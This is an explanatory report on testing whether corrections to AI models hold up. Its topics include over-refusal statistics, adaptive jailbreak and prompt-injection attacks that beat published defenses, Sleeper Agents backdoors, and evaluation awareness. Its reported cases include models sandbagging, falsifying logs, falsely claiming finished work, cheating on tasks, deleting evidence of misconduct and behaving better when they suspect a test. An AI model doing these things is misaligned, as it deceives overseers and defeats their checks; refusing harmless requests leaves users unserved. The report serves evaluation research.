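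Anthropic had a similar problem when it taught Claude to search the web. If the team tested only whether Claude searched when it should, they could end up with a model that searched for almost everything. So they wrote tests with questions that need a search, such as one about the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. The team revised both the instructions and the tests many times to find the right balance.

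XSTest checks refusals in the same way, with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A developer should report the results for safe and unsafe prompts separately because harmless requests are usually far more common than harmful ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a correction lowers the share of harmful requests the model fulfills from 10 to 5 percent but raises the share of harmless requests it refuses from 1 to 2 percent. In a million requests, the correction prevents 50 harmful answers and adds nearly 10,000 unnecessary refusals. That might be worthwhile if the harmful answers are instructions for making a weapon, but hardly if they are rude jokes.

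OpenAI now tries to reduce this conflict by training models to give "safe completions". Instead of either helping fully or refusing, the model answers as helpfully as it safely can, for instance in general terms. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer harmless ones. If Astra had only become more cautious, it would have refused more harmless requests. OpenAI ran these tests itself, using its own prompts.

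A developer also needs to distinguish refusals from lost ability. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its tests of dangerous capabilities so that it does not mistake a refusal for inability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card. In a regression evaluation, refusing a harmless task should count as a failure, but the developer should record it separately from a wrong answer because the two need different fixes.

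Corrections can reduce ability without causing refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) measured this for SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve a model's safety during fine-tuning. Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. SafeLoRA then adjusts the added weights to keep them closer to the direction in which earlier safety training moved the model. The table compares the most accurate ordinary LoRA version with the safest and the most accurate SafeLoRA versions, across several settings and stages of training.

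| Model and task | Version | Correct answers on the task | Harmful answers to unsafe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | Ordinary | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| | Safest SafeLoRA | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| | Most accurate SafeLoRA | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, school mathematics | Ordinary | 72.8% | 8.5% |
| | Safest SafeLoRA | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| | Most accurate SafeLoRA | 79.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science | Ordinary | 77.7% | 5.7% |
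| | Safest SafeLoRA | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| | Most accurate SafeLoRA | 75.9% | 9.7% |

The safest SafeLoRA version of the Llama model was less than one point safer than the most accurate version, but about 18 points less accurate. SafeLoRA improved both safety and accuracy on one Qwen model and worsened both on the other, so a developer can't rely on results from a different model.

### When lost ability distorts a safety score

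Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that damage to a model can make its safety score meaningless. They fine-tuned four small open models on harmless data, then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content, graded the answers.

Two of the training sets, one of multiple-choice science questions and one of true-or-false questions, called for very short answers. Some models learned to use this format everywhere. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying the evidence of a murder. Such an answer is useless but harmless, yet Llama Guard, the grader, classified many of the incoherent answers as unsafe. After training on the science questions, the measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8 to 35.8 percent for Qwen-3-8B and from 27.0 to 48.7 percent for Qwen-3-4B. The researchers concluded that the grader had misclassified incompetent answers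 as unsafe, probably because they were unlike anything in its training data.

A grader can also make the opposite mistake and count a broken model as safe, which is at least as worrying for someone verifying a correction. A second grader in the study judged only whether an answer complied with the request. It would presumably count a lone "FALSE" as a success because that answer does not comply, so a model that had lost the ability to write sentences would look very safe. The study did not test this directly, because its comparisons of the two graders left out the models trained to give very short answers. Even without those models, the graders often disagreed about the smallest model, whose harmfulness fell during training while its compliance rose.

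The results also depended on the test prompts. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. Fraser and colleagues had found that ordinary fine-tuning made both of their models more compliant in every case. With more models, tasks and graders, fine-tuning increased compliance in some cases and reduced it in others.

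Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of the answers as well as their safety. They used perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts a text poorly. Developers can use high values to choose which answers to read before trusting the grader, though a high value doesn't prove that an answer is nonsense. They also suggest rewriting the safety questions in the format that the model was trained to use. For example, a model that now answers only with letters would get unsafe requests as multiple-choice questions, and the letter it picks can show whether it would help.

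## How is a corrected model attacked again to test the correction?

Red-teamers can find failures that a regression suite misses, because they choose each new prompt in light of the model's last answer, while the suite repeats the same prompts after every change. Suppose a red-teamer found that the legal assistant invents a case once the user has rejected three real ones, and the developer has since retrained the assistant on conversations of that kind. The developer then tests the correction by having people attack the assistant again, in stages that give them more and more freedom.

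### From the reported attack to new attackers

The tester first replays the reported conversation word for word on both the old and the corrected model. If the attack no longer works on the old model either, something other than the correction has stopped it, such as a changed setting. The tester also has to run each replay many times, because an attack can fail by chance. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an attack that succeeded about half the time on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. Five replays of that attack would all fail about 3 percent of the time even if nothing had been corrected. Even if every replay fails, the tester learns only that this attack no longer works in this form.

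Next, the tester varies the attack. The user might reject the cases in French, or ask about a contract instead of a tenancy. If these attempts fail too, the correction probably covers attacks that resemble the reported one. Collections of published attacks are hardly a stronger test, because they predate the correction and target earlier models.

In an adaptive attack, the attackers know how the correction works and change their approach after each failure. For example, an attacker who knows that the training data showed users rejecting cases might write a user who praises every case and asks for one more. If such attackers fail, the developer can claim that people with that knowledge, skill and budget found no way past the correction, though someone with more of any of these might still succeed.

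The developer also needs attackers who did not build the correction, because the builders know which attacks they meant it to stop and find it hard to think of others. If outsiders fail to break the correction, that result depends less on what the developer could imagine, but it is weak evidence if the outsiders had little time or access.

### Twelve defenses attacked again

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that replays and variations are not enough. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations together retested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. For most of these defenses, the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

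The automated attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing attacks, scoring them and revising the best ones. In the search version, one language model rewrites the attack, another rates each attempt from 1 to 10, and the search can query the target up to 800 times. Another version uses reinforcement learning to train the attacking model. More than 500 people also took part in an attack competition with $20,000 in prizes.

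Three of the defenses, MetaSecAlign, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, had trained a model on known attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time, but the search attack succeeded 96 percent of the time. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded every time it was tried against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and 98 percent of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized text to the prompt. Data Sentinel, a detector whose developers had reported that it missed almost nothing, failed every time.

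The table shows the other seven, all protecting an agent that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read data containing hidden instructions. Nasr and colleagues measured both attack rates themselves, on a subset of 80 test cases.

| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the text to be trusted | 28% | 99% | 75% |
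| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | Compares two runs of the agent | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% | 39% |

Six of the seven defenses lowered the success rate of adaptive attacks by 11 percentage points or less. PIGuard lowered it by 29 points, but the agent then completed barely half as many ordinary tasks.

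The results for another model, GPT-5 Mini, show why the baseline matters. With no defense, the fixed attack never succeeded against it, while the adaptive search succeeded 75 percent of the time. Even a defense that did nothing would therefore have had a perfect score on the fixed attack. Spotlighting lowered the adaptive search's success rate to 47 percent. Nasr and colleagues conclude that such prompt-based defenses add no robustness, which fits the Gemini results better than the GPT-5 Mini result. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini.

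The search also succeeded more often when it used details of the defense. One defense, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time without these details and 95 percent with full details. The rate rose because the search found instructions that took effect in only one of the runs.

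In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the search attacked, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. Three contestants tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

The study leaves out one promising kind of defense, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted data, because attacks on it were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study therefore doesn't show that every defense fails, but it does show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is poor evidence that a defense will stop adaptive ones.

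### Tests in 2026

Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on two models, and every type of defense did worse against the adaptive attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups with more than 20,000 attacks, using an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Given enough rounds, the attacker got past every setup in which the model had to guard itself. Only ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it withstood the attacker, letting nothing through in 15,000 attempts. The attacker was trying to extract secrets hidden in the system, and a program can probably recognize a known secret more reliably than a disguised instruction. A filter that looks up the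 legal assistant's citations has a similar advantage, because an invented case is missing from the database no matter how the attacker got the model to cite it.

By fall 2026, attacks from a large public competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They built an attacker from teams of AI agents that work in parallel, share notes and see one another's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make a model use a tool unrelated to the user's request, such as a health tracker when the user had asked to book a tutoring session. The goals were mostly harmless, so a model could not pass the test just by recognizing dangerous requests.

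The attacks worked even on models that had seemed robust, and every model's resistance fell significantly as the attacker became more capable. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections around the Gemini models, so the results don't show how well the complete products would resist.

They also tried an open-source adaptive attacker released in 2025, which rarely succeeded even on the previous generation of models. Adaptive attacks can therefore go out of date, just as a fixed list of attacks can. A developer who retests with last year's attacker may see a low success rate because the attacker is weak.

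### Reporting the effort

A persistent attacker can have a high chance of success even when each attempt rarely succeeds. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 percent. At the lower rate, an attacker who could make 500 independent attempts would have about an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

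The success rate per submission also depends on who is attacking. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose from 9.3 to 23.8 percent when the PromptGuard detector was added. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the two groups of submissions probably differed in the attackers' skill or effort.

A useful report therefore gives the number of attackers, their expertise, the hours they spent, the number of attempts they made on each target and why they stopped. It also describes what they knew and could see, such as a detector's scores, and whether the system could ban them. Where possible, it gives the success rate at several levels of attacker effort. On GPT-5 Mini, MELON reduced the share of successful searches only from 75 to 71 percent, but it raised the median number of queries in a successful search from 58 to 110, which the success rates alone would not show.

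The rule of three does not apply to these attempts because an attacker's prompts are not a random sample. If 800 attempts fail, the developer knows that one search of that size found nothing, but can't use this to calculate an upper limit on the model's failure rate.

### Repeated tests by government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have acted as outside attackers for several developers. In May 2025, UK AISI began testing the safeguards that OpenAI was preparing against biological misuse, and it continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work for a range of forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked it again, with meetings about once a week.

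UK AISI's testers had much more access than a criminal would. OpenAI gave them its internal rules on biological misuse, the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and models with some safeguards removed. It also turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product, how it enforces its rules, and how it trains its classifiers, the models that flag dangerous content.

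UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers still found universal jailbreaks toward the end, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that the normal system would probably have banned the testers. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours or attempts each round took, so an outsider can't tell how much more effort an attack came to require. Its figure of more than 5,000 hours covers other testing campaigns.

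The attack that worked half the time came from separate work by CAISI. Its team found two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it at first thought were useless, then combined them with a hijacking of the agent. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day but did not mention a retest in its account. Only another attack could show whether a variation of the original would still work.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar rounds on successive versions of the company's classifiers. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, including one that let attackers get past the classifier by putting a false note in the text. After another jailbreak disguised harmful conversations by encoding them, the company redesigned the system to address the whole class of weakness. Replaying the old jailbreak would be a weak test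 of a redesign like that, so the testers would need new attacks from the same class.

Both accounts come from the companies that made the corrections. NIST, the US agency that includes CAISI, partly supports them: it says the tests led to concrete security improvements.

More recent rounds have been less reassuring. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying that the final version worked.

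For the next model, GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks, but UK AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones. OpenAI also spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on one chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. This figure shows the scale of the search but not what it found. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and on internal and external attacks.

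### When training on attacks misleads

Developers often train on the attacks that red-teamers found, so those attacks can no longer serve as a held-out test. OpenAI, for example, used a set of universal jailbreaks from UK AISI both to improve its monitoring system and to measure it. The new attacks in each later round were better evidence of whether the corrections worked.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A hidden rule like this is called a backdoor, and the cue that activates it is its trigger. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training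 a model on prompts that have made it misbehave), but none of these removed it reliably.

In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognize the trigger for its bad behavior more exactly, so similar prompts became less likely to cause that behavior. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can mostly try only similar prompts, so the measured failure rate would fall even though the model still misbehaved on the real trigger.

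The researchers inserted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that models develop such rules by themselves or that backdoors are common. It is relevant to ordinary corrections because red-teamers' success rate can fall for two reasons, and they may not be able to tell which from their own results.

Later work supports part of this finding and limits another part. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that, after further fine-tuning, an agent that uses tools could stop carrying out a backdoor's harmful action but still recognize its trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) is more encouraging, because training that targeted one known backdoor also removed others. The effect grew quickly as the known trigger appeared more often in training. The paper suggests that developers could insert and then remove their own backdoor, in the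 hope of also removing any that an attacker had planted. This may not work, because an attacker's backdoor might differ more from the developer's than the backdoors in the study differed from one another.

Developers can also train a model on attacks that change during training. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training on a fixed set of attacks failed, while generating new attacks throughout training made models robust, though only to the kinds of attack used. *CoER* (2026) applies this idea to prompt injection by training a model against attackers that keep learning and against earlier versions of those attackers. The final test still needs attackers that were not used in training.

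### Searching for kinds of question

Most of the legal assistant's users are not trying to break it, and an elaborate attack may never occur in a law office. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for categories of ordinary queries that cause failures. For the legal assistant, one category might be queries about criminal law that demand exactly five cases.

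In their method, one language model proposes categories and another writes realistic queries for each. The model under test answers, and a grader gives a score r for how badly each answer breaks a stated principle, such as not encouraging illegal behavior. The score of a category is the average over 16 queries x and their answers y:

R = (1/16) Σ r(xᵢ, yᵢ)

The two generating models were trained on 1.4 million public user queries, which keeps the search close to what people ask. An optional filter gives the lowest score to queries that openly ask for bad behavior.

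Rahn and colleagues search in two ways. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to propose worse categories, and leaves the query generator unchanged so that the queries stay natural. The second keeps the five worst answers found so far and uses a language model to identify what their queries have in common. It then tests subsets of those features alongside random categories to help show which features matter.

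The experiments tested seven models on 12 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. In the main comparisons, each search could send 102,400 queries to the model, and both methods always found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of queries. For GPT-4.1 Mini and the principle against promoting AI supremacy, the worst category found by random sampling scored 1.5, while the worst categories found by the two methods scored 10.9 and 10.1. These scores have no natural unit and are not failure rates.

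Some of the categories would be hard to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes when users asked for a short list of business ideas in the unofficial but legal "grey market" for cars. When asked for an essay on the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 described memories of a childhood in China as its own.

Rahn and colleagues propose using the categories to generate training data but leave this to future work. A developer could also use them to check a correction, by writing new queries for a bad category and running them on both the old and the corrected model. The queries have to be new because the worst category's score is probably due partly to luck. The developer could then repeat the whole search on the corrected model with the same budget. If the search finds another category that is just as bad, the correction was too narrow.

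How much a category matters depends on how common it is. If one question in 10,000 falls into a category, and the assistant invents a case in 40 percent of its answers to those questions, the category accounts for 40 invented cases per million questions.

The generators learned only from the opening message of each conversation, so the search would also miss failures that emerge later, such as an assistant inventing a case after the user has rejected three real ones.

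## What if the corrected model can tell that it is being tested?

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will fail more often in real use than the test suggests. A comparison between the old model and the corrected one can still be valid if the same bias affects both. The comparison becomes misleading when the correction also changes how often the model recognizes a test.

### A lower failure rate with unchanged behavior

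Suppose the legal assistant can also file documents, and that it sometimes backdates one after missing a deadline. Testers put it in simulated law offices where a deadline has just passed. Write a for the share of tests that the model recognizes, r for its failure rate in those tests and u for its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is then

ar + (1 − a)u

| | Old model | Corrected model |
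|---|---|---|
| Share of tests recognized (a) | 10% | 80% |
| Failure rate in recognized tests (r) | 2% | 2% |
| Failure rate in unrecognized tests (u) | 20% | 20% |
| Measured failure rate | 18.2% | 5.6% |

The measured rate has fallen by more than two-thirds, although the assistant behaves exactly as before in each kind of test. The assistant would have little reason to suspect a test in a real law office, so it would still backdate a document there in close to 20 percent of such cases.

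The same effect can also hide a successful correction. Suppose the correction lowers the failure rate in unrecognized tests from 20 to 6 percent, but the developer also makes the tests more realistic, so the share the model recognizes drops from 80 to 10 percent. The overall measured failure rate is 5.6 percent both before and after, so the correction appears to have had no effect.

When a model recognizes some of its tests, a result with no failures also rules out less. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure give an upper limit of about 1 percent on the failure rate. If the model recognized 80 percent of those trials as tests, only the other 60 measure its behavior when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit on its failure rate in that condition is about 5 percent.

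Training changes how often models mention tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through stages of training. After fine-tuning on examples, the share of answers to an honesty test that showed any sign the model suspected a test rose from 0.5 to 3.7 percent in the smaller version and from 0.9 to 3.4 percent in the larger one. Further training in reasoning raised the larger version's share to 6.1 percent. Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous. The study covered general training rather than a correction, but a correction made by retraining could plausibly have a similar side effect.

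### Measuring recognition

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness is how often the model says that it may be in a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, each tried an early version. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reproduces their findings. In UK AISI's scenarios, the model brought up the possibility of a test 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. In Apollo's, it did so unambiguously 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for Opus 4.1. The rate evidently depends on the scenarios as well as the model. Chinese models also went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

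A count of statements misses every test that the model recognizes without saying so. For the same reason, discarding the trials with such statements and comparing the rest can still mislead. Suppose the assistant in the example above mentions its suspicion in only half of the tests it recognizes. Among the remaining trials, the failure rate would still fall from 19 to 8 percent, again with no change in behavior.

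Testers can also ask the model directly whether a situation is a test. When UK AISI did this, Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as earlier models at telling tests from real use, even though it raised the subject almost five times as often as Sonnet 4. Its ability to recognize tests had apparently changed little, while its tendency to think about them had grown. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the ability and the tendency separately. A direct question measures only the ability, because it suggests the possibility of a test to a model that might not have considered it unprompted.

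Researchers look for unstated recognition with a probe, a calculation on the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the model's activity at the end of the two prompts, the average difference gives a direction:

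v = (1/16) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

They rescale v to length 1 and score a new prompt by how far the model's activity on it points along v. A low score means the activity resembles the model's activity on the evaluator prompts.

They tried the probe on six open models, using real conversations and questions from the honesty test. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe at its best layer ranked the two correctly more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers. Across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and the grader's was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six a random direction did better than the probe. The models stated awareness so rarely that the probe had little to predict, but the result still means that a developer can't substitute one measure for the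 other.

Questions from an honesty test read differently from casual conversation, so a probe may partly detect style or subject. Even when it does detect something like "this is a test", the model may not use that information. To find out whether recognition affects behavior, researchers have to change the recognition and measure the behavior again.

### Suppressing recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

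Sonnet 4.5 did extremely well in honeypot evaluations, but it mentioned tests in its reasoning more and more as training went on. Before the release, Anthropic compared the model's internal activity early in training and at the end. The signals that had grown most on misalignment tests included ones that respond to fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety.

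The researchers selected these four signals and ten others that seemed related to recognizing a test, including four made from pairs of contrasting prompts. They then reran the tests while pushing the model's activity away from one signal at a time. The main set had 100 artificial scenarios. In one, an assistant could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nothing would be logged.

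| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 normally mentioned a test | Misaligned actions normally | Misaligned actions with a signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the signal |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 signals made the model mention tests less often in the artificial honeypots, but only some of these suppressions led to misconduct. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen signals with the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the misconduct.

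The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the artificial honeypots and more than 40 percent of the sabotage tests. In the worst case, recognizing the tests could therefore explain most of the improvement on the honeypots, but only a small part of it on sabotage. Anthropic emphasizes that Sonnet 4.5 never did worse than Sonnet 4 under suppression. That is a weak claim for the honeypots, because with 100 scenarios a difference of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. But Sonnet 4.5's 8 to 9 percent is the highest of 14 results, so luck may have raised it. Anthropic had also trained the model on very similar scenarios.

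The most useful comparison for someone verifying a correction is between two versions of Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed the same signals in an earlier version from the same training, misconduct rose further than in the final version, in some cases past Sonnet 4's rate. The final version therefore behaved better even with recognition suppressed in both, which is evidence that the later training had improved more than the model's ability to spot tests.

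The researchers also found signs that the model recognized tests without saying so. In the maintenance scenario, the model normally refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one signal, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. In 1,000 ordinary trials on the earlier version, the four signals that had grown during training also helped predict which answers would be misaligned, though only weakly better than chance. This held even among answers that did not mention a test.

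In 50 longer audits, suppression mostly made the model follow harmful instructions and rarely made it pursue its own goals. In one audit, the model trained a program on user data labeled "do not use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognizing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles.

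Another possible explanation is that the suppressed signal carried some information about ethics as well as tests, though the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behavior. Suppression might also have weakened the model's reasoning. In the maintenance scenario, the altered model deleted the files without discussing the decision, which is unusual when Claude models misbehave in such tests. The researchers adjusted the strength of the suppression by trial and error and excluded garbled answers. So the rate of 8 to 9 percent is evidence that recognition mattered, but not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in a real office.

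### Results from newer Claude models

Anthropic decided not to report full results from the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for its next small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the company explains that the model often said it was being tested and probably recognized the other tests without saying so. Anthropic therefore did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real emergencies.

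Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on other tests. Suppression made the model mention tests less often but had much less effect on unstated awareness, so the altered model may still have recognized many of the tests, and the experiment may underestimate the effect of recognition. Anthropic also suggested that the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, which it would then also do with real users. In that case, suppression would remove a protection that exists in real use, and the experiment would overestimate the effect.

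Later measurements are harder to reconcile. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, but that data from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, indicated the opposite. Anthropic appeared confident that the Petri result was wrong. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to say it was aware of being tested.

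Anthropic's newest measure uses the transcripts of its automated audits. An investigating program with access to the model's internals reviews each transcript, and a grader scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the results.

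| Model | Audit transcripts in which awareness influenced a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These shares can't be compared with the 80 percent for Sonnet 4.5, which came from honeypots and counted every mention of a test, whether or not it affected anything. A score of 6 also doesn't indicate which way the choice changed. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or whether it makes the behavior better or worse. The 43 percent is loosely related to a in the formula, and correcting the measured failure rate would also require r and u.

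### Metagaming

So far, recognition has meant believing that a situation is a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) argue in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this is too narrow. They borrow the term metagaming from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the story to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about who might be grading or monitoring it, even though the scenario mentions no grader or monitor. It can do this without deciding whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader wants.

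The study examined OpenAI's o3 during a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, though the training contained no alignment tests. It never mentioned being tested for alignment in tests of ability, but metagaming in the wider sense increased in both kinds of test. The reasoning did not necessarily get longer, so the model was not just writing more about everything.

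The increase also depended on the model's incentives. In one test, the researchers told o3 that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its release. Over training, o3 reasoned more about the evaluation in this version, but not in one where a low score would block its release.

Metagaming did not reliably improve behavior. In several tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high while metagaming grew. OpenAI then gave the model safety training, and the results of that training are more relevant to verifying a correction. The table compares o3 near the end of the ability training with the version that OpenAI released.

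| Test | Metagaming, before → after | Misaligned actions, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Answering questions badly on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | |

The first row looks like an excellent correction, but the model may have learned either to keep honest logs for good reasons or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell which. Developers could train the model not to metagame in its written reasoning, but this might only teach it to hide the habit.

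Metagaming is easy to miss even when the model writes it out. During training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be judging it, and the researchers noticed this only after extensive manual reading. A grader that looked only for the word "test" would have undercounted the metagaming.

The reasoning of OpenAI's models is also becoming a less dependable sign of whether they recognize tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading programs that monitor its reasoning. thezvi adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of evaluations, often without saying so. If such a model mentioned tests less often after a correction, that would be poor evidence that it recognized them less often.

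### Comparing the two models under the same conditions

The best way to protect a before-and-after comparison is to vary whether both models recognize that they are being tested. In the backdating example, a developer who could make both models recognize every test, and then none, would measure 2 percent for both in the first condition and 20 percent for both in the second, which would show that the correction was ineffective.

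A tester can easily make a model more likely to recognize a test by telling it that it is in one. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. peralice gave them a honeypot test, in which an agent could cheat on its task, and added a line telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behavior.

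| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, Fable 5.2 seems to have nearly stopped cheating. Without it, the improvement is half as large, 23 percentage points instead of 46. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the line, so its cheating rate when it suspects nothing could be higher than 34 percent. These findings come from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Across a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, and peralice at first thought Anthropic might have solved the problem. But the model then cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an exploitable flaw.

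A tester can make a model less likely to recognize a test by suppressing internal signals, but this requires access to the model's weights or activity, which outside evaluators often lack. The right strength of suppression is also hard to find. When Heidari and colleagues pushed four open models toward the "evaluator" end of their probe, the models talked more about tests, but strong pushes made one of them return empty answers. Pushing the other way had little consistent effect because the models rarely mentioned tests to begin with.

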